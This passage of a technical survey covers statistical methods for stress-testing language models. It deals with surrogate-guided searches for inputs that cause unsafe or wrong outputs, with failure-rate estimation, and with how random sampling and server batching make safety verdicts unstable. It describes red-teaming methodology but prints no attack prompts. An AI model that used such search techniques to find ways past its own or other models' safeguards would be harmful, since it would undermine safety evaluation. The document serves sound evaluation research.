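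This surrogate can't find a new model's failure on an input that every earlier model passed, which is a serious problem for safety work. The input's average, variance and covariances are all zero, so the rule will never select it and results on other inputs can't change its prediction. A version that uses text embeddings avoids the problem because it gives every input some variance. Huang and colleagues used embeddings in their experiments on finding failures.

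Those experiments targeted Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 tests per run. The rule's picks from the pool caused failures nearly three times as often as random picks on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, and about four times as often on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first failure came after three or four tests on average, compared with nine to twelve for random choice. Tuning the embeddings on earlier results made little difference, with failure rates of 46.0% and 28.0%, against 48.0% and 30.0% without tuning.

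The gains are large, but the failures were wrong answers rather than harmful ones. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so the target's answers varied little between runs. They modelled the pass-or-fail scores as Gaussian, which affects this rule in particular because the surrogate's variance does not depend on the test results. A question with a predicted score of 0.99 can therefore still count as highly uncertain. When choosing from the pool, the researchers compared the rule only with random choice. The experiment therefore supports using a surrogate but does not show whether this rule is better than capped EI, active search or straddle.

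When outputs are random, an input that passes once may fail on a later run. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats finding these hidden failures as a separate search problem. The method runs every prompt a few times, then uses the results and features of the prompts to rank those that have not yet failed. It uses the remaining runs on the prompts that seem most likely to fail. This improved the discovery of hidden failures on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench.

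### Estimating the overall failure rate

A team may want to know how often a model fails across the whole pool, rather than where. ProEval estimates this by Bayesian quadrature, which fills in the untested scores with the surrogate's predictions and averages them. For a pool of $M$ inputs, the estimate and the amount by which a test of $x$ would reduce its variance are

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mu(x_j),\qquad R(x)=\frac{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}k(x,x_j)\right)^2}{k(x,x)+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

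Here $k$ is the covariance after the tests so far. The next test uses the input with the highest $R$, whose score is most informative about the pool's average. A failure that resembles nothing else in the pool has a low $R$, so this rule cannot replace a search for failures.

The table gives the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1% of each dataset, which is 13 to 16 tests. The first four datasets measure agreement with human safety labels. Both surrogate columns use earlier models' scores instead of embeddings.

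| Dataset | Random sampling, no surrogate | Surrogate, random tests | Surrogate, chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| DIVE | 0.108 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| JigSaw | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| StrategyQA | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

On most of these datasets, earlier models' scores account for more of the gain than the choice of tests does.

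Huang and colleagues report that the method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than rival methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate, and that it often needs only one or two samples. They count samples until an estimate first comes that close, which can happen by luck, and a team that doesn't know the true rate cannot tell when it has happened.

Relying on earlier models is risky when the new model behaves differently. For Gemma 3 12B, which is older and weaker than most models in the study, the error on GSM8K was 0.298 with the surrogate and 0.063 with random sampling. For Gemini 3 Flash on DICES, the error was 0.184 with the surrogate and 0.060 with random sampling. To guard against this, ProEval uses only earlier models with similar results on other benchmarks, and gives no estimate when it finds fewer than three such models.

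An error of one percentage point is also far too large when failures are rare. In the running example, 100 of the 100,000 inputs cause failures, so the failure rate is 0.1%, and a one-point error would be ten times the rate the team is trying to measure.

### Measuring and enforcing variety

A search scored by the number of failures it finds can still return fifty versions of the same failure. Lee and colleagues measure overlap between failures with Self-BLEU, which tends to rise with the number of texts in a set. To compare methods fairly, they average the score over 100 random groups of 100 failures from each method's results.

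Huang and colleagues use two other measures. One uses a determinant, as the batch rules above do, computed here from the dot products between the embeddings. They take its logarithm and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The other is topic entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of texts in topic $t$ and there are $T$ topics, it is

$$H=\frac{-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t}{\log_2 T}$$

With ten topics, an even spread gives a topic entropy of 100%. If 90% of the texts fall in one topic and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 24%. The combined score is half the topic entropy plus a quarter of the embedding measure. It therefore cannot exceed 0.75, although the paper describes a score of 0.90 or more as a sign of highly distinct failures.

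The table shows failure rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the combined variety score in brackets. In the last three rows, Gemini 3 Pro writes new questions.

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% (0.59) | 7.0% (0.59) |
| ProEval's choice from the pool | 48.0% (0.54) | 30.0% (0.55) |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% (0.64) | 7.3% (0.69) |
| New questions based on probable failures | 40.3% (0.71) | 27.7% (0.73) |
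| The same, with assigned topics | 26.0% (0.74) | 31.3% (0.73) |

When ProEval chose from the pool, topic entropy was slightly higher than for random choice, but the embedding measure fell from 1.00 to about 0.7. The search covered the topics at least as evenly as random choice did, but the texts it chose were more alike.

Assigning topics is a direct way to enforce variety. The software groups the pool into topics and treats each as an option in a bandit problem. It favours topics that have produced many failures or that it has rarely tried, then prompts the generator to apply a known failure pattern to the chosen topic. On StrategyQA, this added little variety and found so many fewer failures that the generator did better without guidance. On GSM8K, it found slightly more failures with the same variety. The results were better on GPT-5, a stronger target, where the topic method with tuned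 embeddings found failures in 18.9% of StrategyQA tests, against 5.1% without guidance.

Variety can also be part of the objective. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) adapts active search so that each further find in a class is worth less. For example, if $n$ failures in a category are worth $\log(1+n)$, the first adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10. A search with this objective moves to a new category when the expected gain there is higher, so it needs no separate penalty for repetition. The team has to define the categories, however, and that choice limits how varied the results can be.

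None of these measures shows whether two failures have the same cause. Fifty failures on fifty topics may come from one weakness that a single change to the model would fix, and two nearly identical requests may expose different faults. A more direct test would be to retrain the model on some of the failures and check which others disappear, but outside testers can rarely do that.

### When expected improvement is the right aim

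EI suits a team that wants to know how bad the worst case is. In a test of an agent with access to a company's accounts, the score might be the amount of money the agent moves without permission. If the decision to release the model depends on the largest possible loss, finding the second-largest adds little, so q-EI's focus on the best member of each batch suits this goal. A score in dollars also has no ceiling at 1 to limit the search.

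EI is also useful in an ordinary search before the team has found any failures, as long as graded scores can guide it towards the threshold. A search for the most severe case depends even more on the scoring scale, because the judge has to distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. If dozens of outputs already score 1, the team needs a finer scale before it can continue.

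## What random model outputs do to expected improvement

Expected improvement (EI) assumes that each input has one score. When outputs vary from run to run, each input has a distribution of scores, so the team has to decide which feature of that distribution to maximise before it can search for the "worst" input.

### Four possible aims

Write $Y(x)$ for the score of a fresh run on input $x$. Suppose for now that the judge is always right and that a score of 0.5 or more means a failure. The team could maximise:

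- the mean score, $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$
- the failure probability, $p(x)=P(Y(x)\ge 0.5)$
- a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is the lowest value that at least 99% of runs do not exceed
- the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent runs, $1-(1-p(x))^k$

These aims can favour different inputs. Suppose input A always gets a hedged answer that scores 0.45. Input B's answers score 0.6 on 20% of runs and 0.1 on the rest, and input C's answers score 1.0 on 3% of runs and 0.05 on the rest.

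| Input | Mean score | Failure probability | 99th percentile | At least one failure in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 | 0% |
| B | 0.20 | 20% | 0.60 | 89% |
| C | 0.08 | 3% | 1.00 | 26% |

A has the highest mean, although it never fails. B fails most often, and C has the most severe failures.

Ranking inputs by their chance of at least one failure gives the same order as ranking them by failure probability, but the differences between inputs shrink. In 200 runs, B is almost certain to fail at least once, and C has a 99.8% chance of doing so. The two are equally dangerous if someone can keep retrying, but in ordinary use B does harm about seven times as often. Even very rare failures matter at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a failure probability of one in a million produces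 about one harmful output a day if users send a million such queries a day.

A Gaussian process with a noise term predicts the mean score, so a team that applies the usual method without choosing an aim is maximising the mean and would rank A first. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, the mean equals the failure probability, so maximising one maximises the other. But the search then loses the graded scores that could guide it before it finds any failures.

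### How noisy one run is

With a pass-or-fail judge, $Y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $Y^2=Y$, the mean of $Y^2$ is also $p$, and the variance of a single run is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}[Y]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The noise therefore depends on how often the input makes the model fail. It is largest when the model fails half the time, and is zero when it always or never fails.

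| Failure probability | Standard deviation of one run | At least one failure in 10 runs | At least one failure in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

An input that fails once in a hundred runs will usually pass ten tests in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fail, the team would have to use 300 of its 2,000 evaluations, or 15%, on that input.

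The usual noise term assumes bell-shaped errors with the same variance for every input, so it fits badly when each run gives only 0 or 1. Suppose 95 of the first 100 inputs never make the model fail and the other five do so half the time. The true noise variance is 0.25 for those five inputs, but the average across all 100 is 0.0125. A surrogate that uses the average treats a single result on any of the five as twenty times more precise than it is, and treats results on the other 95 as noisy when they are exact.

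Graded scores can be almost as noisy as binary ones. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ can have a variance of up to $m(1-m)$, and it comes close to that limit when a model either refuses outright or complies fully.

The formulas also assume that runs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same pass-or-fail model but warns that temporary server conditions can make repeated runs resemble one another. If they do, 100 runs contain less information than the table implies.

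### How often verdicts change

*The Instability of Safety* provides the most direct measurements. A judge labelled each response to 876 harmful requests as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
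| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Across all 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, labels changed for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. (The earlier figure of 32% for Llama came from a different judge.) Some of these changes are only between a refusal and a partial answer. When partial answers count as refusals, the average across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

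The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. This is strong evidence against a noise term with the same variance for every input.

Five runs per input can measure a model's overall failure rate well, but they are also too few to find most of the inputs that can fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reports separate tests of 5,694 inputs, with five and 150 runs per input, at a low temperature of 0.2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150, but the number of inputs with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% in both tests, but the number of failing inputs rose from 84 to 290.

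All the models in these two studies are small and open. Larger models may be more or less stable.

### Why temperature zero is not exact

A model's output for the same input often changes between runs even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) should in principle keep it constant. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73% of requests at this setting, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

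Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times.

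A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers when it was given the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Changes of this kind happen only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed text alone and in groups of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4% of steps with the smallest gap between the top two tokens. In another test with the same number of steps, higher numerical precision reduced the number of changes from 320 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 to 45 in the more precise float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

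They also found that the effect can disappear at certain text lengths. With texts of 512 tokens, one model's results were identical at every group size they tried, but with 384 tokens, about half the steps showed small numerical differences at some group sizes. A team that checks repeatability on inputs of only one length may therefore be misled.

When a model's output text changes, its safety label usually stays the same. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero and found that grouping changed 0.51% of safety labels. One reviewer checked 63 apparent changes and judged 17 real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a set of 15 models, rates before any such check ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

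These rates are much lower than the 5% to 12% in *The Instability of Safety*, partly because five runs give a label more chances to change than a comparison of two conditions does. The judge also contributed, since in at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero it gave identical text different labels.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draws. An effective fix is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the group size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. When Kadadekar reran 55 inputs that had shown changes, 22 changed label again under the standard software and none did under the modified version. The modified software is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A team that uses a commercial model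 through the internet usually cannot choose the server's software. If a team runs the target model itself, sending 100 inputs in parallel also changes the group size, so a batch search can create some of the noise in its own results.

### The inflated incumbent

When scores are exact, the incumbent is the true score of the best input so far. When scores are random, that value is unknown, and software that ignores the noise uses the highest observed score instead. Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, note that this score is unreliable because its variance can be high. It is also biased upwards, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one.

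Suppose the team has tested 200 inputs once each. All of them have a true mean of 0.3, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 200 independent standard normal numbers is 2.75 on average, so the expected top score is

$$0.3+0.2\times 2.75=0.85$$

The surrogate now predicts a mean of 0.6 for an untested input, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This input has about a 98% chance of being truly better than anything found so far. But with an incumbent of 0.85, $z=(0.6-0.85)/0.15=-1.67$ and

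$$\mathrm{EI}=(-0.25)\times 0.048+0.15\times 0.099=0.003$$

If the incumbent were the true 0.3, $z$ would be 2 and EI would be 0.30, a hundred times as large.

A high incumbent lowers EI proportionally less for uncertain inputs, so they move up the ranking. Because the search uses only the ranking, lowering EI by the same proportion for every input would do no harm.

| Untested input | EI with incumbent 0.3 | EI with incumbent 0.85 |
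|---|---|---|
| Predicted 0.6, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Predicted 0.3, standard deviation 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

The search now selects unusual inputs that the surrogate predicts will be no worse than the rest, and passes over an input that would probably be an improvement.

More testing makes the inflation worse. With the same noise, the expected top score is 0.80 after 100 inputs and 0.99 after 2,000. The highest observed score can never fall, so one lucky result affects every later round. If the search stopped after the 200 tests, the basic method would return an input with a score of about 0.85 and a true mean of 0.3.

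With a pass-or-fail judge, a single failure sets the incumbent to its maximum of 1. If the team tests 200 inputs once each, and each has a failure probability of 0.01, there is an 87% chance that at least one fails. An input that fails 60% of the time then offers no improvement, because a true failure probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and colleagues limit this problem by capping past scores, so that a lucky score cannot raise the incumbent above the failure threshold.

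Lucky failures also turn up in real tests. Of the 84 Gemma inputs that failed in the five-run test, eight never failed in the 150-run test, and neither did seven of Qwen's 771. An input with a failure probability of 2% has only about a 5% chance of passing 150 runs, so most of these inputs probably fail less often than that, or the judge made a mistake. They made up a much larger share of Gemma's failures because Gemma failed less often. When searching for rare failures, we should therefore expect many early finds to be flukes of this kind.

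Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, tested a version of EI for problems with two objectives, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range. Over the search, the method used up its evaluations trying to improve on results that noise had made look better than they were, and it ended with a narrow cluster of solutions. A single pass-or-fail run on an input that fails half the time has a standard deviation of 50% of the range, ten times as much.

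### One test per input

Noise-free expected improvement is zero at every input already tested, so the search never tests the same input twice. When the model's outputs are random, a high score may be luck, and the team never finds out because it doesn't retest that input.

The search also treats inputs that pass by chance as safe from then on. If 100 inputs each fail 10% of the time and the team tests each of them once, about 90 will pass. Among the Qwen inputs that passed all five runs in the short test, 16% failed at least once in the 150-run test.

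The team also cannot simply repeat some tests and add the results to the data. Two tests of one input give the covariance matrix two identical rows, so it has no inverse. The model would have to pass through two different scores at the same point, which is impossible.

### False bumps in the surrogate

An exact-fit surrogate treats every random difference between scores as a real difference between inputs and extrapolates it to untested inputs. Suppose three very similar inputs lie on a line in the embedding space, each a tenth of a length scale from the next. All three have a true mean of 0.4, and the surrogate's prior has the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The team tests the first two, which by chance score 0.3 and 0.5.

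With the Matérn kernel described earlier and no noise term, the surrogate continues the apparent rise and predicts 0.69 for the third input, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the model included noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would predict 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The noise-free prediction is therefore wrong by a large amount, despite its small standard deviation.

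Refitting the surrogate with a shorter length scale flattens the bump, but each test then gives less information about other inputs. A batch search can waste more evaluations, because the team may send many to the same false bump before any result comes back.

### What greedy decoding fixes and what it hides

Greedy decoding removes most of the noise. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Scores at temperature zero are therefore stable enough for noise-free EI to be a reasonable approximation. Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their chatbots.

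But most chat products sample their replies, and a greedy test can misstate how often they fail. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses. If it refuses with probability 0.6, greedy decoding always produces a refusal, while a sampled reply is harmful 40% of the time. If the probability of refusal drops to 0.49, greedy decoding always produces a harmful answer, although the failure probability has risen only to 51%. So greedy decoding can hide common failures and exaggerate others. It can also make the results harder for the surrogate to fit, because a small change in the failure probability between two paraphrases can become a jump from 0 to 1.

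Angell and colleagues measured how many harmful answers greedy decoding can miss. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
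| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with more than 1,000, Llama failed on more.

The right-hand column partly reflects the number of attempts, and each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Position* for tests with many trials. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false failure for 63% of requests. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that this judge raised false alarms less often than that, at least on those models.

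Comparing averages avoids the first problem, since an average does not rise just because there are more samples. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, across 1,024 sampled answers to a query, average toxicity was well above what greedy decoding showed for every model tested. But the direction varies, and in *The Instability of Safety* full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, perhaps because very random answers were less coherent. A team therefore cannot correct greedy results by adding a fixed margin.

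If the product runs at temperature zero, greedy tests measure the right behaviour, apart from the server effects. For other products, Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings and judging each one separately. Repeating a greedy test mostly returns the same answer, so it gives almost no information about how often a sampled reply would fail.

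## Acquisition rules and repeats for noisy scores

A noise term in the surrogate largely removes the false bumps, because the predictions no longer have to pass through every observed score. But the incumbent in expected improvement (EI) may still be a lucky score, and the team still has to decide when to test an input again.

### A predicted score as the incumbent

The simplest remedy is to replace the best observed score with the surrogate's highest predicted mean. In the earlier example, 200 inputs all had a true mean of 0.3, but one scored 0.85 by chance. The surrogate also uses the scores of similar inputs, so it might predict a mean of 0.40 for that input.

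| Untested input | EI with incumbent 0.85 | EI with incumbent 0.40 | EI with the true 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 0.6, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Predicted 0.3, standard deviation 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The more promising input now ranks first, as it should.

This change adds almost no computation, but it treats the prediction as exact. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) found in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* that the change often led to clusters of similar tests and too little exploration.

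The new incumbent also makes repeats possible. If an input's predicted mean equals the incumbent, its EI is 0.4 times its predicted standard deviation, even if the team has already tested it. Each repeat lowers that standard deviation, so another input eventually ranks higher.

The fixed failure threshold that Lee and colleagues use after the first failure is also unaffected by lucky scores, but it does not discourage repeats. With a threshold of 0.5, an input whose true mean is known to be 0.8 keeps an EI of 0.3 however often the team tests it. Software that combines this threshold with a noise term therefore has to forbid or limit repeats.

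### Augmented expected improvement

Augmented EI, which dates from 2006, multiplies EI by a factor that is small where the surrogate is already confident:

$$\mathrm{AEI}(x)=\mathrm{EI}(x)\left(1-\frac{r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+r^2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the predicted mean and $r$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one run. The incumbent is the predicted mean of the input that has the best predicted mean after a deduction for uncertainty. If $r = 0.2$, an untested input with $\sigma(x) = 0.3$ keeps 45% of its EI, while a well-tested one with $\sigma(x) = 0.05$ keeps 3%.

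Letham and colleagues point out that the multiplier does not follow from any stated goal and rests mainly on empirical results. They also report that augmented EI and the knowledge gradient, described below, generally did best in a 2013 benchmark of rules for noisy problems.

The multiplier is awkward for pass-or-fail scores. The version documented in Picheny and Ginsbourger's *AEI {DiceOptim}* takes a single number for the noise variance of the next test, but that variance depends on the unknown failure probability. If the software adjusted the variance for each input, an input with a standard deviation of 0.2 would keep 26% of its EI if it failed 5% of the time and only 7% if it failed half the time. The rule would therefore penalise the inputs that a safety team most wants to find.

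### Noisy expected improvement

The true mean scores of the tested inputs are unknown, but the surrogate gives a joint distribution over them. Letham and colleagues' noisy EI averages ordinary EI over that distribution.

1. The software fits a surrogate with a noise term to all the scores so far.
2. It draws one plausible set of true means for the tested inputs. Similar inputs tend to get similar values.
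3. It treats these values as exact results, updates a noise-free copy of the surrogate with them, and takes the highest as the incumbent.
4. It calculates ordinary EI for every untested input.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and averages the results.

With $N$ draws, and $f^{(i)}$ for the set of true means in draw $i$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{NEI}(x)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{EI}\left(x\mid f^{(i)}\right)$$

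Suppose the team has tested inputs A and B but not C. The surrogate predicts means of 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C, with standard deviations of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. The three predictions are uncorrelated. Three draws from them might look like this:

| Draw | True mean of A | True mean of B | Incumbent | EI of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
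| 3 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The average EI of C is 0.11. Using the predicted mean of 0.40 as the incumbent would give 0.14, which is too high because B is sometimes better than A, and the better of the two has a true mean of 0.44 on average.

The software builds a batch greedily, adding one input at a time as described earlier, and in step 2 it also draws true means for the pending inputs. When scores are exact, the method gives the same result as ordinary EI with pending inputs.

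Late in a search, each draw contains more than a thousand numbers, one for every tested or pending input. Letham and colleagues use quasi-random draws, which cover the distribution more evenly than random ones, so they need fewer. On one test problem, 16 quasi-random draws located the best next test as accurately as 50 random draws.

### How noisy expected improvement performed

Letham and colleagues compared noisy EI with three other methods on four synthetic problems with two to six parameters. Each search used 50 tests, five to start and then nine batches of five, and they ran every search 100 times. Noisy EI did best on three of the problems. On the fourth, it tied with a form of entropy search, which chooses the tests that should most reduce uncertainty about where the optimum lies. On the other three, entropy search did worse than EI with a predicted mean as the incumbent.

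These problems also had noisy constraints. The simpler EI rule tended to cluster its tests at points that had good scores but might break a constraint, so part of noisy EI's advantage came from handling constraints better. A search for failures usually has no constraints, so the gain there could be smaller. The researchers also gave every method the true noise variance, which a safety team would have to estimate.

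Two experiments used noisy EI on live systems at Facebook. The first tuned six parameters of a system that selects and ranks content. After 31 quasi-random configurations, noisy EI proposed a batch of three, and one of them satisfied the constraint and beat both the existing settings and all 31 earlier configurations. The second experiment tuned seven compiler settings to reduce the processor time that Facebook's servers used. Each test took several hours, and usually three ran in parallel. After 30 quasi-random configurations, noisy EI chose 70 more. The 83rd test gave the best result, and the new settings went into the public version of the software. Neither experiment compared noisy EI with another search method.

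More recent evidence also favours batch rules that average over simulated scores. *Choosing a suitable acquisition function for batch Bayesian optimization* (2025) reports that qLogEI and a simulation-based upper confidence bound converged faster on a noisy version of a standard six-dimensional test function, and depended less on the starting points, than an upper confidence bound with local penalisation.

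### Gaussian noise and single tests

Noisy EI assumes normally distributed random errors. This assumption was reasonable at Facebook, where each measurement combined many user visits or server requests, but it fits a single pass-or-fail run poorly.

In the earlier example, 100 inputs have an average noise variance of 0.0125. If the surrogate starts with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for an input, a failure on the first run raises the prediction to 0.90 with that noise variance. A beta distribution, the standard model for an unknown probability, would give 0.65 with the same starting mean and standard deviation. The Gaussian model's update is too large because, with so little noise, the failure counts as a nearly exact measurement.

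Averaging several runs brings the errors closer to a normal distribution, but only if the runs include a reasonable number of both passes and failures. Ten runs are roughly enough when an input fails half the time, but when it fails 2% of the time, even 100 runs contain only two failures on average. Estimating the noise from a few runs is also risky. Five passes in a row have a sample variance of zero, and a surrogate given that value as the noise variance would treat the input's failure rate as exactly zero.

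Noisy EI also never repeats a test, because every draw treats the values of the tested inputs as exact. In a continuous space, the search can instead test a point very close by, which gives almost the same information, but a fixed pool of texts may contain no such neighbour. Letham and colleagues say that this property "prevents NEI from being useful for discrete problems", so a team that wants to use noisy EI on a pool needs a separate rule for repeats.

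### Corrected expected improvement

Zhou and colleagues found a way to include the incumbent's uncertainty without simulation. They take the tested input with the highest predicted mean, $x^+$, and ask how much better a candidate $x$ would be. The difference between the two true means is normal, with variance

$$\tilde\sigma^2(x)=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(x^+)-2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,x^+)$$

Corrected EI is the ordinary EI formula with $\mu(x^+)$ as the incumbent and $\tilde\sigma(x)$ in place of $\sigma(x)$.

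Suppose $x^+$ and two candidates, D and E, all have a predicted mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15. D's score has a correlation of 0.95 with the score at $x^+$, and E's is uncorrelated with it. If the incumbent is the predicted mean at $x^+$, both candidates have an expected improvement (EI) of 0.060. Corrected EI is 0.019 for D and 0.085 for E, because D's score is probably very close to that of $x^+$. This makes the search less likely to cluster around its best result.

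Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmark functions, with noise of up to 10% of each function's range, and on the compression of three neural networks. It did better than standard EI in both sets of tests, but they warn that the differences between rules may disappear in high dimensions or under extreme noise. For an input that fails half the time, the noise in a single pass-or-fail run is 50% of the score's range, five times the highest level in their benchmarks.

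Corrected EI can repeat a test on any input except the current best, $x^+$, because the difference between $x^+$ and itself is always zero. The search therefore never directly retests the input whose position is most likely due to luck.

### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient measures how much a test is expected to raise the highest predicted mean:

$$\mathrm{KG}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_u \mu_{n+1}(u)-\max_u \mu_n(u)\right]$$

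Here $\mu_n$ and $\mu_{n+1}$ are the surrogate's predictions before and after testing $x$. Repeating a test can be useful because it may show that the current favourite is worse than it looked, in which case the team can switch to another input.

In this example the noise in one run has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the inputs are uncorrelated.

| Input | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Noisy EI | Knowledge gradient |
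|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, already tested | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.024 |
| G, already tested | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.000 |
| H, untested | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Noisy EI selects H, while the knowledge gradient selects F again. The gap between F and G is small compared with the uncertainty about F, so another test of F could well change which of them the team returns.

This rule suits a search for the single worst input in a pool. It is slow to compute because each candidate test can change the predictions for the whole pool, and because the rule has no exact formula in continuous spaces. Researchers have extended it to batches, but it still has the wrong aim for a team that wants many failures, since confirming that one failure is worse than another does not increase the number found.

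### When a repeat is better than a new input

Binois, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Replication or exploration*, worked out when a repeat is the best next test if the aim is accurate predictions everywhere. Write $c(x,u)$ for the surrogate's covariance between the true means of inputs $x$ and $u$, and $r^2(x)$ for the noise variance of one run. For a fixed pool, one more test of $x$ reduces the total variance of the predictions by

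$$G(x)=\frac{\sum_u c(x,u)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+r^2(x)}$$

The numerator is large when $x$ is informative about many other inputs, and noise increases the denominator. Let $G^*$ be the highest value among the inputs already tested. A repeat is at least as good as any new test if every untested input satisfies

$$r^2(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_u c(x,u)^2}{G^*}-\sigma^2(x)$$

Repeats are best when the untested inputs are too noisy for a single run to be informative. Binois and colleagues also look several tests ahead, comparing two orders: testing a new input now and running repeats later, or running repeats now and testing a new input later. Looking further ahead tends to produce more repeats.

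Their surrogate jointly fits one Gaussian process for the mean and another for the logarithm of the noise variance, so some regions can be much noisier than others. It would suit graded scores from a language model, where scores for two inputs with the same mean can vary by very different amounts. With pass-or-fail scores, the failure probability already determines the noise, so a probit or logistic surrogate needs no second process.

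Repeats also make the surrogate faster to fit. The software can replace all the scores for one input with their average and divide the noise variance by the number of runs. This does not change the predictions if the noise variances are known. If the team ran 2,000 evaluations on 400 inputs, the covariance matrix would have 400 rows instead of 2,000, and inverting it would take about 1/125 of the time.

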